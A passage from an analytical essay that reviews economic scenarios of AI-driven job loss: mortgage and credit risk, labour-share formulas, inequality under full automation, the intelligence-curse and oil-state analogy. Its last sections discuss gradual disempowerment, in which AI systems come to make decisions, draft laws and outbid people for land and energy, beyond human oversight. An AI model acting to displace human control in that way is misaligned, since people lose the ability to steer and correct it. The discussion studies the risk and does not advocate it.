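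Citrini's scenario places the first large downgrade of software debt in April 2027 and Zendesk's default in September 2027, so the credit part of the scenario could not be checked by the end of 2026. Chen proposes counting the prediction as wrong if, through 2028, defaults on loans to private-equity-owned software companies stay below their historical rate and the values of private and public loans stay within two percentage points of each other.

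### Mortgages

American home loans come to about $13 trillion, far more than private credit. In 2008, lenders lost money on loans to people who could never afford them. The borrowers in Citrini's scenario have credit scores of 780 or more, made a 20% down payment and had well-documented salaries. The memo says their loans "were good on day one" but go bad because the salaries disappear. By June 2028, house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and late payments have risen in neighbourhoods where technology and finance workers live. Late payments nationwide are still far below 2008 levels, and Citrini presents a full mortgage crisis only as a possibility for the second half of the year.

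Chen's estimate of how quickly such borrowers would default is alarming. He assumes a borrower defaults when income drops below debt payments, and that income varies by about 20%. The chance of default is then

Φ(−ln *r* / 0.2),

where *r* is income divided by debt payments and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. His typical prime borrower has an *r* of 1.5, so the chance is 2.1% a year. After a 20% pay cut it is 18.1%, and after a 30% cut it is 40.3%.

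But an *r* of 1.5 means that debt payments take two-thirds of the borrower's income, far more than lenders normally allow a prime borrower. If payments take 45%, which is already high, *r* is 2.2, and the formula gives a 0.2% chance of default after a 20% pay cut and about 1.4% after a 30% cut. The chance reaches 30% only when income halves. Chen's result is therefore mostly due to the high debt payments he assumed. Modest pay cuts across the professions would not cause a prime mortgage crisis unless many people lost at least half their income and did not recover it. The formula also ignores savings, a partner's salary and the option of selling the house, all of which make default less likely, though selling gets harder when prices are falling and the likely buyers have lost their jobs too.

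Chen adds that a national crisis needs three conditions together. The lost income must not come back, the losses must hit many similar borrowers at once, and borrowers must be unable to renegotiate their loans. He cites two cities that suffered badly without causing a national crisis. House prices fell 40% in Detroit as the car industry collapsed in the 2000s, and 30% in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s. San Francisco and Seattle could suffer similar local crashes, especially because, as Citrini itself argues, people in the same few professions bought the homes there.

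The borrowers were in good financial shape in late 2026. Unemployment and new benefit claims were both low, so there was no large group of newly jobless professionals to miss payments. Chen's test for mortgages is whether people with high credit scores in technology cities fall at least 90 days behind more often than similar borrowers elsewhere.

### A stress test of the whole chain

The Predistribution Initiative, an American non-profit that works with investors to reduce inequality, tried to estimate the total cost of these losses. Its head, Delilah Rothenberg, says in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* that the work began before Citrini's memo. In January she had heard Dario Amodei predict GDP growth of 5–10% a year alongside unemployment of 10–20%, and she could not see who would buy the extra output. Her group built its scenarios with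 help from Claude.

The resulting paper, *Modeling ghost GDP*, has four scenarios, with unemployment at 4.4%, 10%, 15% and 20%. In the mildest, called Light, nobody loses a job, but about 16 million people move into insecure work and lose $160 billion in pay, or $10,000 each. GDP falls by 1.0%, but the lost pay is only about 0.5% of GDP, so the model must assume that the initial loss roughly doubles as it spreads through the economy. In the Aggressive scenario, GDP falls by 11.5%, more than the 9.1% fall in the 2020 pandemic recession.

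| | Light | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.4% | 20% |
| Fall in GDP | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Household loan defaults | $133–153 billion | $731–963 billion |
| Corporate loan defaults | $283 billion | $0.9–1.1 trillion |
| Fall in value of company bonds | $795 billion | $2.5–3.8 trillion |
| Fall in share prices | 20–25% | 83–96% |
| Losses at insurers, which hold $9.0 trillion | $427–608 billion | $1.9–2.5 trillion |
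| Total value at risk | $15–18 trillion | $62–72 trillion |

More than nine-tenths of the total in each scenario comes from share prices, and the debts and defaults that Citrini concentrates on are small by comparison. The share-price figures are hard to accept, since in the Light scenario a 1% fall in GDP cuts the stock market's value by at least a fifth. Rothenberg says that the numbers are not forecasts and that, to isolate the effect of lower pay, the model leaves out whatever companies gain from AI. That makes sense for studying wages but not for valuing shares, because the money that workers lose in these scenarios goes largely to shareholders. A company that halves its payroll is worth more than before unless it then loses enough customers, so the model would have to include both the savings and the lost customers to show which effect is larger.

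The insurance figures are more informative. In the Light scenario, insurers lose 5–7% of their assets, about as much as the whole cushion in the example above. If that were right, life insurers would be in danger even without a rise in unemployment, and the chain of events in Citrini's memo could happen with much less AI than the memo assumes. But the result depends on the same doubtful market losses, and insurers usually hold far fewer shares than pension funds.

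### The market on 23 February

Citrini published its memo on a Sunday. On Monday, 23 February 2026, the Dow fell 821 points, IBM lost nearly 13%, and DoorDash, the memo's main example of a doomed middleman, lost 6.6%, according to Linas. He counts 16 million readers on X. One of them, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, shared the memo with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), another reply that borrowed Citrini's title, says the memo "helped trigger" the market's fall. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners even though the programme occasionally told them it was fiction.

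The best evidence that the memo influenced the market is which shares fell. The memo names DoorDash and KKR as losers, and a general fall in the market wouldn't single them out. But IBM, which fell furthest of the companies Linas lists, doesn't appear in the memo. Investors had also been selling software shares for months because they feared AI would replace the products, and they had tariffs to worry about. Brady (2026), who writes Fortune's newsletter for chief executives, reported on Tuesday that European shares were falling as new American tariffs of 10% took effect. The memo probably gave nervous investors a list of shares to sell, and perhaps a reason to sell them that day. Nobody can say with much confidence how many of the 821 points it accounts for.

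The fall in share prices after the memo also doesn't make its forecast more likely, because the traders who sold had no new information about layoffs. But investors were prepared to believe that trouble at software companies could reach KKR, which suggests that some of them already thought private credit was fragile.

### The memo's market markers for October 2026

In Citrini's scenario, the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq above 30,000 in October. Over the next four months, the yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%.

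The share prices are a poor test of the memo. Many people who expected AI to make companies richer would also have forecast a rising market, and Citrini's optimistic opponents start from the same boom. The memo differs in claiming that October was the peak. That claim would take time to check, because in Citrini's scenario, shares drift sideways for months before the first sharp fall in 2027.

The bond marker is more specific. Yields fall when investors expect weak spending and lower interest rates, and Citrini imagines bond investors noticing the damage to consumers before shareholders do. The marker's four months run until February 2027. In December 2026, with the economy growing fast and interest rates about to rise, bond investors had little reason to expect the collapse in spending the memo describes. Experts can also change their minds about bonds quickly. According to a Bloomberg headline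 listed by Citadel Securities, Flight warned in July of a "cruel summer" for US bondholders, but had reversed his bearish view of long-term bonds by 25 August.

A fall in yields to 3.2% would not settle the argument either, because yields also drop when investors expect lower inflation. They might expect that in Bloch's boom, where service prices fall by about 10% a year.

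## Who owns the gains

Whether lost wages drag down spending depends partly on who receives the money instead, and in most of the scenarios it goes to whoever owns the machines. In Citrini's memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024 and 46% in 2028. The last ten points would be worth about $3.2 trillion a year in an economy the size of America's in early 2026. In the memo, almost all the gains from AI go to the owners of computing power and the shareholders of AI laboratories.

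*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that new technologies increase inequality by raising the incomes of capital owners as well as those of highly skilled workers. But cheaper machines also make the workers who keep their jobs more productive, which can raise their pay, so labour's share of income can rise or fall.

### A formula for the labour share

Economists often describe production with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) function. If firms pay workers and owners according to what each adds to output, the labour share is

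(1 − *a*)*L*^ρ / (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

*L* is the amount of labour. *K* is effective capital, meaning machines, buildings and software measured by what they can do, so a chip that does twice the work counts twice. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when their relative cost changes. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machinery per worker when σ is 2, and about 5% more when σ is 0.5.

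Whether more capital per worker lowers labour's share, as in Citrini's scenario, depends on σ. Labour's share falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028 in that scenario, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises from 0.79 (44/56) to 1.17 (54/46), a factor of 1.49. In the formula, this ratio is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^ρ. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so effective capital per worker has to rise by a factor of 1.49², or about 2.2. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same rise in capital cuts the ratio to 0.35, which raises labour's share to about 74%. Labour's share rises in this case because firms still need people to work with the more plentiful machines, so workers can charge more.

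A 2.2-fold rise in four years is 22% a year, which is very fast for a capital stock that includes buildings and vehicles. It is less implausible for effective capital, which also rises when chips and software improve. The required rise would be 3.3-fold if σ were 1.5 and elevenfold if it were 1.2.

Under the formula, wages can also rise while labour's share of output falls, a possibility missing from Citrini's story. At σ = 2, the same 2.2-fold rise increases output per worker by 48% and wages by 22%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI from other capital and reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity is above about 3. Citrini's workers lose both share and pay, which requires either that AI replace people very easily or that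 a slump hold wages down.

### What past estimates say about AI

Most past estimates put σ below 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States from the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, but notes that this range covers ordinary capital and offers little evidence about AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) identifies a similar problem with economy-wide estimates, which combine so many types of equipment that they can't show how easily a particular firm could replace its staff with AI.

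*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a way to estimate σ from how AI companies divided their research budgets between computing power and people from 2014 to 2024, as the relative cost of the two changed. The method assumes that AI contributed no thinking of its own before 2025, so it measures how well a researcher can make do with more experiments and fewer colleagues, not how well AI can do the colleagues' work.

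AI could lower the labour share mainly by learning tasks that only people could do, which would raise *a*. The calculation above misses this effect, however accurate the estimate of σ, because it holds *a* fixed and assumes that AI only adds more machines to work machines already do. If AI took over 18% of the work people are now paid for, at the same cost, the labour share would fall from 56% to 46% of national income whatever σ is, and the difference would go to owners.

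Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5, which by the simple formula should protect workers as capital accumulates. But in their extreme scenario the labour share still falls from 60% to 45%, because a machine can fully replace a person within any task that AI learns. The low elasticity only softens the fall. In Citrini's scenario, the labour share would be about 47% instead of 46% if AI did its newly acquired 18% of paid work at half the former cost and other costs stayed the same, because customers would spend less on that work and more on everything else.

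As the website The State of AI points out, the paper's tables show that in the extreme scenario, capital income is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while workers' total pay is about half a percent higher. Korinek and colleagues expect workers to do better in the long run. High returns lead investors to build more machines until returns fall back to normal, and in standard models the gains then go to wages. Their scenarios end in 2030, before much of that building can happen.

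### Workers, companies and countries

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats a higher capital share, greater income inequality and job displacement as separate possibilities that can occur in different combinations. The scenarios are less careful about such distinctions. Citrini's discussion of the owners of compute conflates the division between capital and labour with the division between a few AI and chip companies and all other firms. If a dollar of profit moves from Zendesk to OpenAI, OpenAI's shareholders gain and Zendesk's lose, but labour's share of income stays the same.

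Workers can lose income without any AI company gaining much. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that the developers of a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the profits it made possible. Railway owners, for example, gained less than the people who bought and sold the goods their trains carried. Developers still tend to gain more than the average firm.

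Citrini's own chapter on delivery apps follows the older pattern. Competition between the apps leaves most of the fee to the drivers, so labour's share of that business rises, at least until driverless vehicles arrive. The memo doesn't explain why AI laboratories escape the same competition, even though in its scenario a free Chinese model starts the rush into shopping agents and agents keep getting cheaper. Its case is stronger for chips, because few companies can make them. In the memo, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is still running at more than 95% of capacity in the middle of the slump.

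Taiwan and South Korea do very well in the memo because they supply the data centres, while India loses its income from selling programmers' time. India's loss is one example of a wider problem. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of labour and could make it more productive by importing equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries can no longer catch up this way once machines do the work, and that countries' incomes per person then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil and minerals would help only a few countries, since natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

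When a country rents its AI from abroad, part of the wages its workers lose goes to American or Chinese firms. In the United States, a displaced office worker's lost pay at least becomes income that the same government can tax.

### Money that buys results

Shortly before he wrote his scenario, Laine explained why a society like the one in its later chapters would stop changing. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), which first appeared on his blog as "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", begins with the observation that rich people currently find it hard to turn money into achievements. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had less money for most of its history, but beat Blue Origin easily.

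Laine gives three reasons why talent is hard to buy. It is hard to recognise without having some yourself, it is scarce, and the most talented people often care about something other than pay. AI that can do people's jobs removes all three obstacles. A company can copy an AI that makes a breakthrough, so everyone who can afford the chips gets the same star researcher, and the copies compete on price. The AI also has no artistic vision or private mission that would make it refuse a dull job.

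If AI can do skilled work, people with money can buy results directly, while talented people without money can achieve very little. Founding a company has been the usual way for ambitious outsiders to gain power, but an investment fund could run hundreds of AI start-ups without hiring a founder. Science closes to outsiders sooner, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Laine thinks politics may stay open longest, because voters probably want a human to do the job.

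He doubts that governments would redistribute wealth. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or plague. People who own a lot when AI replaces labour would therefore keep their advantage and pass it on to their descendants. His best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on income from machines instead of oil, but people matter only because of what a relative did before AGI.

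Poverty is a smaller part of his argument. He calculates that if rich Americans gave away 1% of the country's billionaire wealth, the gift would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth once that wealth had doubled 16 times. That would take a few years if the economy doubled every few months. He later wrote that many readers had taken the essay as advice about saving or a complaint about inequality, when he had meant to write about power and whether outsiders could still change the world.

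Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* frames the argument in terms of investment returns. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and the ranking never changes. This also assumes that everyone saves at the same rate. If savings rates differ, ranks can change, but only slowly and only among families who had something to invest at the start. A family with $1 million whose wealth grows by 20% a year would take about 54 years to overtake one with $10 million growing at 15%.

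### Inequality that keeps growing

The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expect the gaps to widen. Their essay, published on 29 December 2025, about a year after Laine's, starts from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the growth.

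Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that when the rich accumulated machines, there weren't enough workers to use them all, so each extra machine earned less and each worker earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also argue that if machines could already do without people, each new invention would have raised the growth rate permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

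Full automation would remove this correction. Full automation here means that machines can make every product, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn high wages, but production would no longer need them. Almost all income would then come from owning capital, and ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

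Owning shares matters more than owning wealth in general, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in houses. A modest house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips, robots or electricity, and the rich in an automated economy won't want to buy it. Trammell and Patel expect that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95 even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same proportion, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

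They expect savings rates and returns to differ between families, so they see no limit to inequality short of one group owning nearly everything. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 20% a year and reinvests all of it, while another has $100,000, earns the same 20% and spends a quarter of what it earns. After 50 years the first family has about $91 billion and the second about $108 million. The second family is about a thousand times richer than it was, but the first is now 840 times as rich as the second, up from 100 times.

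Large investors also have better opportunities. The fastest growth often happens in private companies, which most people cannot buy into. When the essay appeared, the Sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, but a worker with an ordinary retirement account could not. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep rising because small investors struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. Founders with no family money sometimes overtake old fortunes today, but in an automated economy, AI systems would start the companies and the gains would go to the systems' owners.

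They conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop this. Without one, they write, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when the changeover happened, or to whichever of their heirs save the most and invest for the long run.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The economist Brian Albrecht replied ten days later in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). He finds it plausible that AI will make capital easier to substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income. But he distinguishes a rise to 60 or 70% from a rise to 100%, which would require either that people have no advantage over machines at any task, even a relative one, or that capital grows without end.

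Capital grows without end only if the return on each new machine always exceeds the cost of owning it. That cost includes the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and the value the machine loses as it ages. AI hardware loses value quickly because the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for people also keeps producing better hardware. If a machine loses 30% of its value a year, it has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

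The CES formula helps show what Albrecht and his opponents disagree about. When σ is above 1, the annual return on extra capital never falls below *a*^(σ/(σ − 1)) times output per dollar of capital. With *a* at 0.44, σ at 2, and $3 of capital for every dollar of annual output, that floor is about 6.5%, too low to cover depreciation on machines that lose a tenth of their value each year. Investment would stop, and workers would keep part of national income. If machines could do every task, *a* would be 1 and the floor would be 33%, which equals Albrecht's hurdle. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore requires nearly complete automation and machines that are cheap or durable.

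Trammell has since qualified the claim that complete automation would leave workers with almost nothing. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls the standard argument "too quick", because customers value some goods partly because a person made them. Some listeners will pay for a human violinist even if a robot plays better. If people spend more on such goods as they get richer, labour could keep a noticeable share of income even where machines can do everything.

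Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of the essay, says the essay neglects the transition. It also takes up the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that if there are too few chips to do everything, firms will use them where they add most and pay people to do the rest, even work that AI does better. This protects wages only as long as compute stays scarce compared with the work people want done, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make it less scarce.

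The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many other responses in *Dos Capital*. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied that open markets do more for people than redistribution, since competition passes the gains to buyers. Bloch's optimistic 2028 scenario relies on the same mechanism. Mowshowitz answers that lower prices don't help someone with no income. Competition among robot owners also cannot pass the whole gain to buyers if electricity, land or chips are scarce, because their owners can raise prices.

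Ordinary people would probably gain little through their shares and pensions, though this is another common hope. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. If the ten points of GDP that Citrini moves from wages to profits reached households in these proportions, the bottom 90% would receive 0.7 of a point between them, compared with a loss of five points if they had borne even half of the lost wages. Workplace pensions would probably spread the gains somewhat further, but 42% of Americans had no shares in 2022. In Citrini's memo, many people's savings are also at risk, because their annuities are invested in loans to the software companies that AI is ruining.

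Some of those who replied accept the inequality and ask whether it matters. The economist Tom Holden argues that what people consume matters, rather than what they own, so governments should tax consumption. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where somebody else owned a galaxy, provided he could enjoy his wealth in peace. Patel thinks such gaps would be hard to justify. Mowshowitz is more concerned that the very rich will turn money into political power.

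Albrecht also argues against the proposed tax. If savers require a certain return after tax, a tax on capital makes them invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. A worldwide agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less. This objection applies mainly while wages are still a large part of income. Once almost nobody lives on wages, the tax has little wage income left to reduce, though it would still slow growth.

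Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their property. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge had already rejected the idea that humans could live comfortably on the income of an AI economy simply because they owned it at the start. The analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to assume that AI with such abilities would remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. The economy-centred scenarios make that assumption, so the objection applies to Laine's story as much as to Trammell and Patel's essay.

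### Income shares in 2026

The labour share depends on which part of the economy is measured. Citrini calls its 56% a share of GDP, but the number matches labour's share in American businesses outside farming, where Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has recently reached as much as 44%. Across the whole economy, capital's share is lower and has changed less. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60% in 2026. By that standard, Citrini exaggerates how far labour's share had already fallen before AI, though a ten-point drop in four years would be extraordinary on either measure.

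The employment figures for late 2026 suggest that labour's share was falling. Hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November and the number of jobs by about half a percent, so employers' total wage bill grew by roughly 3.5%. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter. If that pace continued for a year while prices rose 2%, a labour share of 60% would fall to a little over 58%, a smaller drop than the two and a half points a year that Citrini's scenario requires. One quarter of fast growth is weak evidence of a trend, and hourly pay leaves out most bonuses and share grants, which are a large part of pay at technology companies.

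A fall in the labour share of that size is harder to attribute to AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did only 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, so it could hardly have shifted more than one percentage point of national income from labour to capital in total. High profits from a boom would produce the same figures, and the labour share often falls in a strong economy before wages catch up.

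So far, much of the money has gone to the companies that supply AI. Business investment in AI is income for chip makers, builders and power companies, but only a minority of the companies in McKinsey's survey had seen any effect on their own operating profit. Shareholders in software companies such as ServiceNow lost heavily, even when the company was selling more AI than planned.

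## How citizens lose their leverage

Economic leverage is the influence citizens have because states and firms need their work, taxes and spending. Even a nurse with no savings has some, because she can go on strike and the government would lose her taxes if she emigrated. Drago and Laine's theory of the intelligence curse describes what rulers and employers do once they no longer need these contributions.

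### The argument in six steps

Drago and Laine assume that governments and companies look after people mainly because it pays. Set out in order, their argument has six steps.

1. States and firms invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can vote out, overthrow or walk away from those in charge.
2. AI and robots will in time do almost all work better and more cheaply than people.
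3. States and firms will then get their income from AI, and money spent on people will bring no return.
4. Any state or firm that goes on spending heavily on people will fall behind rivals that spend on AI.
5. Those in charge will therefore spend less on schools, welfare and whatever else made people productive.
6. Without wages, people will have little power to object, and the institutions that protected them will decay.

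Silicon Valley's job market shows what Drago and Laine mean by investing in people. Technology companies offered their staff stock options, free meals and laundry service because an unhappy programmer could join a competitor. Governments that depend on taxes have a similar reason to fund schools, roads and reliable courts, since educated people whose property is safe earn more and pay more tax. People who earn more can demand more, and Drago and Laine think liberal democracy owes much of its success to this loop.

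They expect some readers to reply that customers will always want people to do certain jobs, such as teaching. Most parents would rather leave their children with a person than a machine, but somebody has to pay the teacher. If governments no longer profit from educated workers and parents have no wages, neither will pay for human teachers.

They also answer Berger's question about who would buy all the output. States want territory, companies want to enrich their owners, and a billionaire may want to colonise Mars. These buyers could trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves, and the economy would serve ordinary consumers less and less.

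The last two steps are the hardest to defend, because a government can lose its reason to do something and keep doing it. Drago and Laine accept that culture and inertia are strong, but think incentives win in the long run. One of their examples comes from a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues on how rivalry between states shapes their societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite fought with bronze weapons and chariots, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, after which power spread more widely and inequality fell. On this view, citizens of rich countries are lucky that educated, free populations have also made states strong, and AI could end that connection.

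### Oil states as the model

The idea comes from the study of countries that live off oil or minerals. Economists call income from owning something scarce a rent. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), drawing on earlier work on the Middle East, defines a rentier state as one in which foreigners pay the rents, the money goes straight to the government, and only a few people work to produce it. Such a government gains little by making its people more productive. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

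Some rentier states do look after their people. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were poor in the 1970s, when long-ruling autocrats took over, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion, and Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power and spend on the public when they are afraid of it.

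Drago and Laine don't expect a ruler's fear of revolt to protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. A ruler who buys off the public after a revolt can return to repression later. AI would also help the state notice almost any threat early, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine use Norway as their example of a country that escaped the resource curse through good government. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service and working courts before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. They doubt that many countries could copy it. When they announced the series online, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show the effect of good institutions.

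Another reason to doubt Norway as a precedent is that it relies only moderately on oil. In Ross's index of oil-reliant states, Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait and 34% in Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and much of the rest comes from people who work. Norway therefore shows that a good democracy can cope with a moderate amount of rent, but not what would happen to one that got almost all its revenue from AI.

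AI could be a worse resource curse than oil. Oil states still need workers, soldiers and officials, and because oil runs out, their rulers have a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia has been trying to do. A government with capable AI and robots would not need people for those jobs, and its source of wealth would not run out.

### Does oil really weaken democracy?

Most of the evidence for applying the model to AI comes from oil. Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East, even after he controlled for other causes. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. That fits the model, because farming employs many people and the money usually goes to private growers.

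Ross proposed several reasons for the pattern and found at least some support for each. Governments with oil can tax lightly and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. They can also afford larger security forces. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as a better-educated population, that tend to lead to democracy. The first two reasons could easily apply to a state funded by AI, where a monthly payment to every citizen might serve as the favour. The last matters less for rich countries, whose people are already educated. Ross also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever made people demand democracy, though they had provoked revolts, mainly in the countryside.

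Comparing countries is risky, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it came to depend on oil. They found no resource curse. In *The big oil change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and agreed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s. From about 1980, however, Andersen and Ross found a pronounced curse. They attributed the change to governments in developing countries, which had begun to collect the oil money themselves in the 1970s.

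The data also have many gaps. The political scientist Ranjit Lall estimated the missing values statistically, and his results support Andersen and Ross, but again only for the period after governments nationalised their oil industries. His results also suggest that oil and other non-tax income has prolonged dictatorships and destabilised democracies since 1980. Other researchers found that the post-1980 effect did not hold up when they varied the analysis.

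Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied the opposite case, 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is what the theory predicts when rulers need their citizens again.

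Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, nevertheless think the general claim is wrong. They find that any political curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even this disappears once they correct for a sample that contains only states that survived. Latin American oil producers, including Mexico, became democracies, as did Indonesia. Oil may even have helped some new democracies last. They also note that oil income did not save the Shah of Iran in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained his fall partly by his lack of an alliance with any independent social class.

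The best-supported claim is the narrow one that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and described the evidence for this as robust. This is bad news for people in Laine's China or North Korea. It is much weaker evidence that America or France would stop being democracies, and Drago and Laine themselves cite a study in which oil did no harm to countries that were already fairly democratic when they found it.

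Another problem with the analogy is that oil seems to have affected politics only after governments took control of the revenue. American AI companies are private, so they are more like the foreign oil companies before the 1970s. The government can tax them, but they can fund campaigns, refuse to sell, or threaten to move. If AI profits stay in private hands, the companies may gain the leverage that citizens lose.

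### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published three months before *The Intelligence Curse*, makes a similar argument that does not depend on rulers being selfish. It examines the economy, culture and the state. People can steer each of these deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but they also influence them simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is probably more important. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

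Their example for the economy is coffee. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because she also does useful work. If AI does the work, most people stop earning wages. If AI also chooses suppliers, makes investments and recommends purchases, people's preferences influence the economy less, even when they still have money to spend.

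Ideas, customs and art have depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful idea might survive without human believers. A state also needs people to serve as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can use their judgement when they apply a bad law, and soldiers can refuse an order, but software that a government controls completely would do neither.

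Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society can harm another just as effectively as it can correct it. The state can regulate business, for instance, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to change both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies with growing profits could do the same, and favourable laws would then increase their profits further.

Corrections can also create a new weakness. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. This gives the government economic leverage over its citizens, who have no wages to fall back on if it later turns against them. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI carries a similar risk, because it lets officials decide what people may say.

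In Drago and Laine's scenario, rulers know that they no longer need the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, citizens can lose their leverage without anyone wanting it or even noticing. A manager lets AI make a decision because a competitor already does. A minister follows the AI's advice because it is usually better than her own judgment, and a lonely man prefers an AI companion because it is more patient. Each has a good reason, but together their choices leave people with less and less to do.

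If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the elite may lose control along with everyone else, and its entrenchment might last only until then. Politicians would still hold office, but AI would draft their laws and explain to them what the existing laws mean. Company owners would also struggle to follow what their AI systems did. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer direct anything, much like the owners at the end of Laine's scenario, who grow richer without understanding how. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

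### Soldiers, police and the threat of revolt

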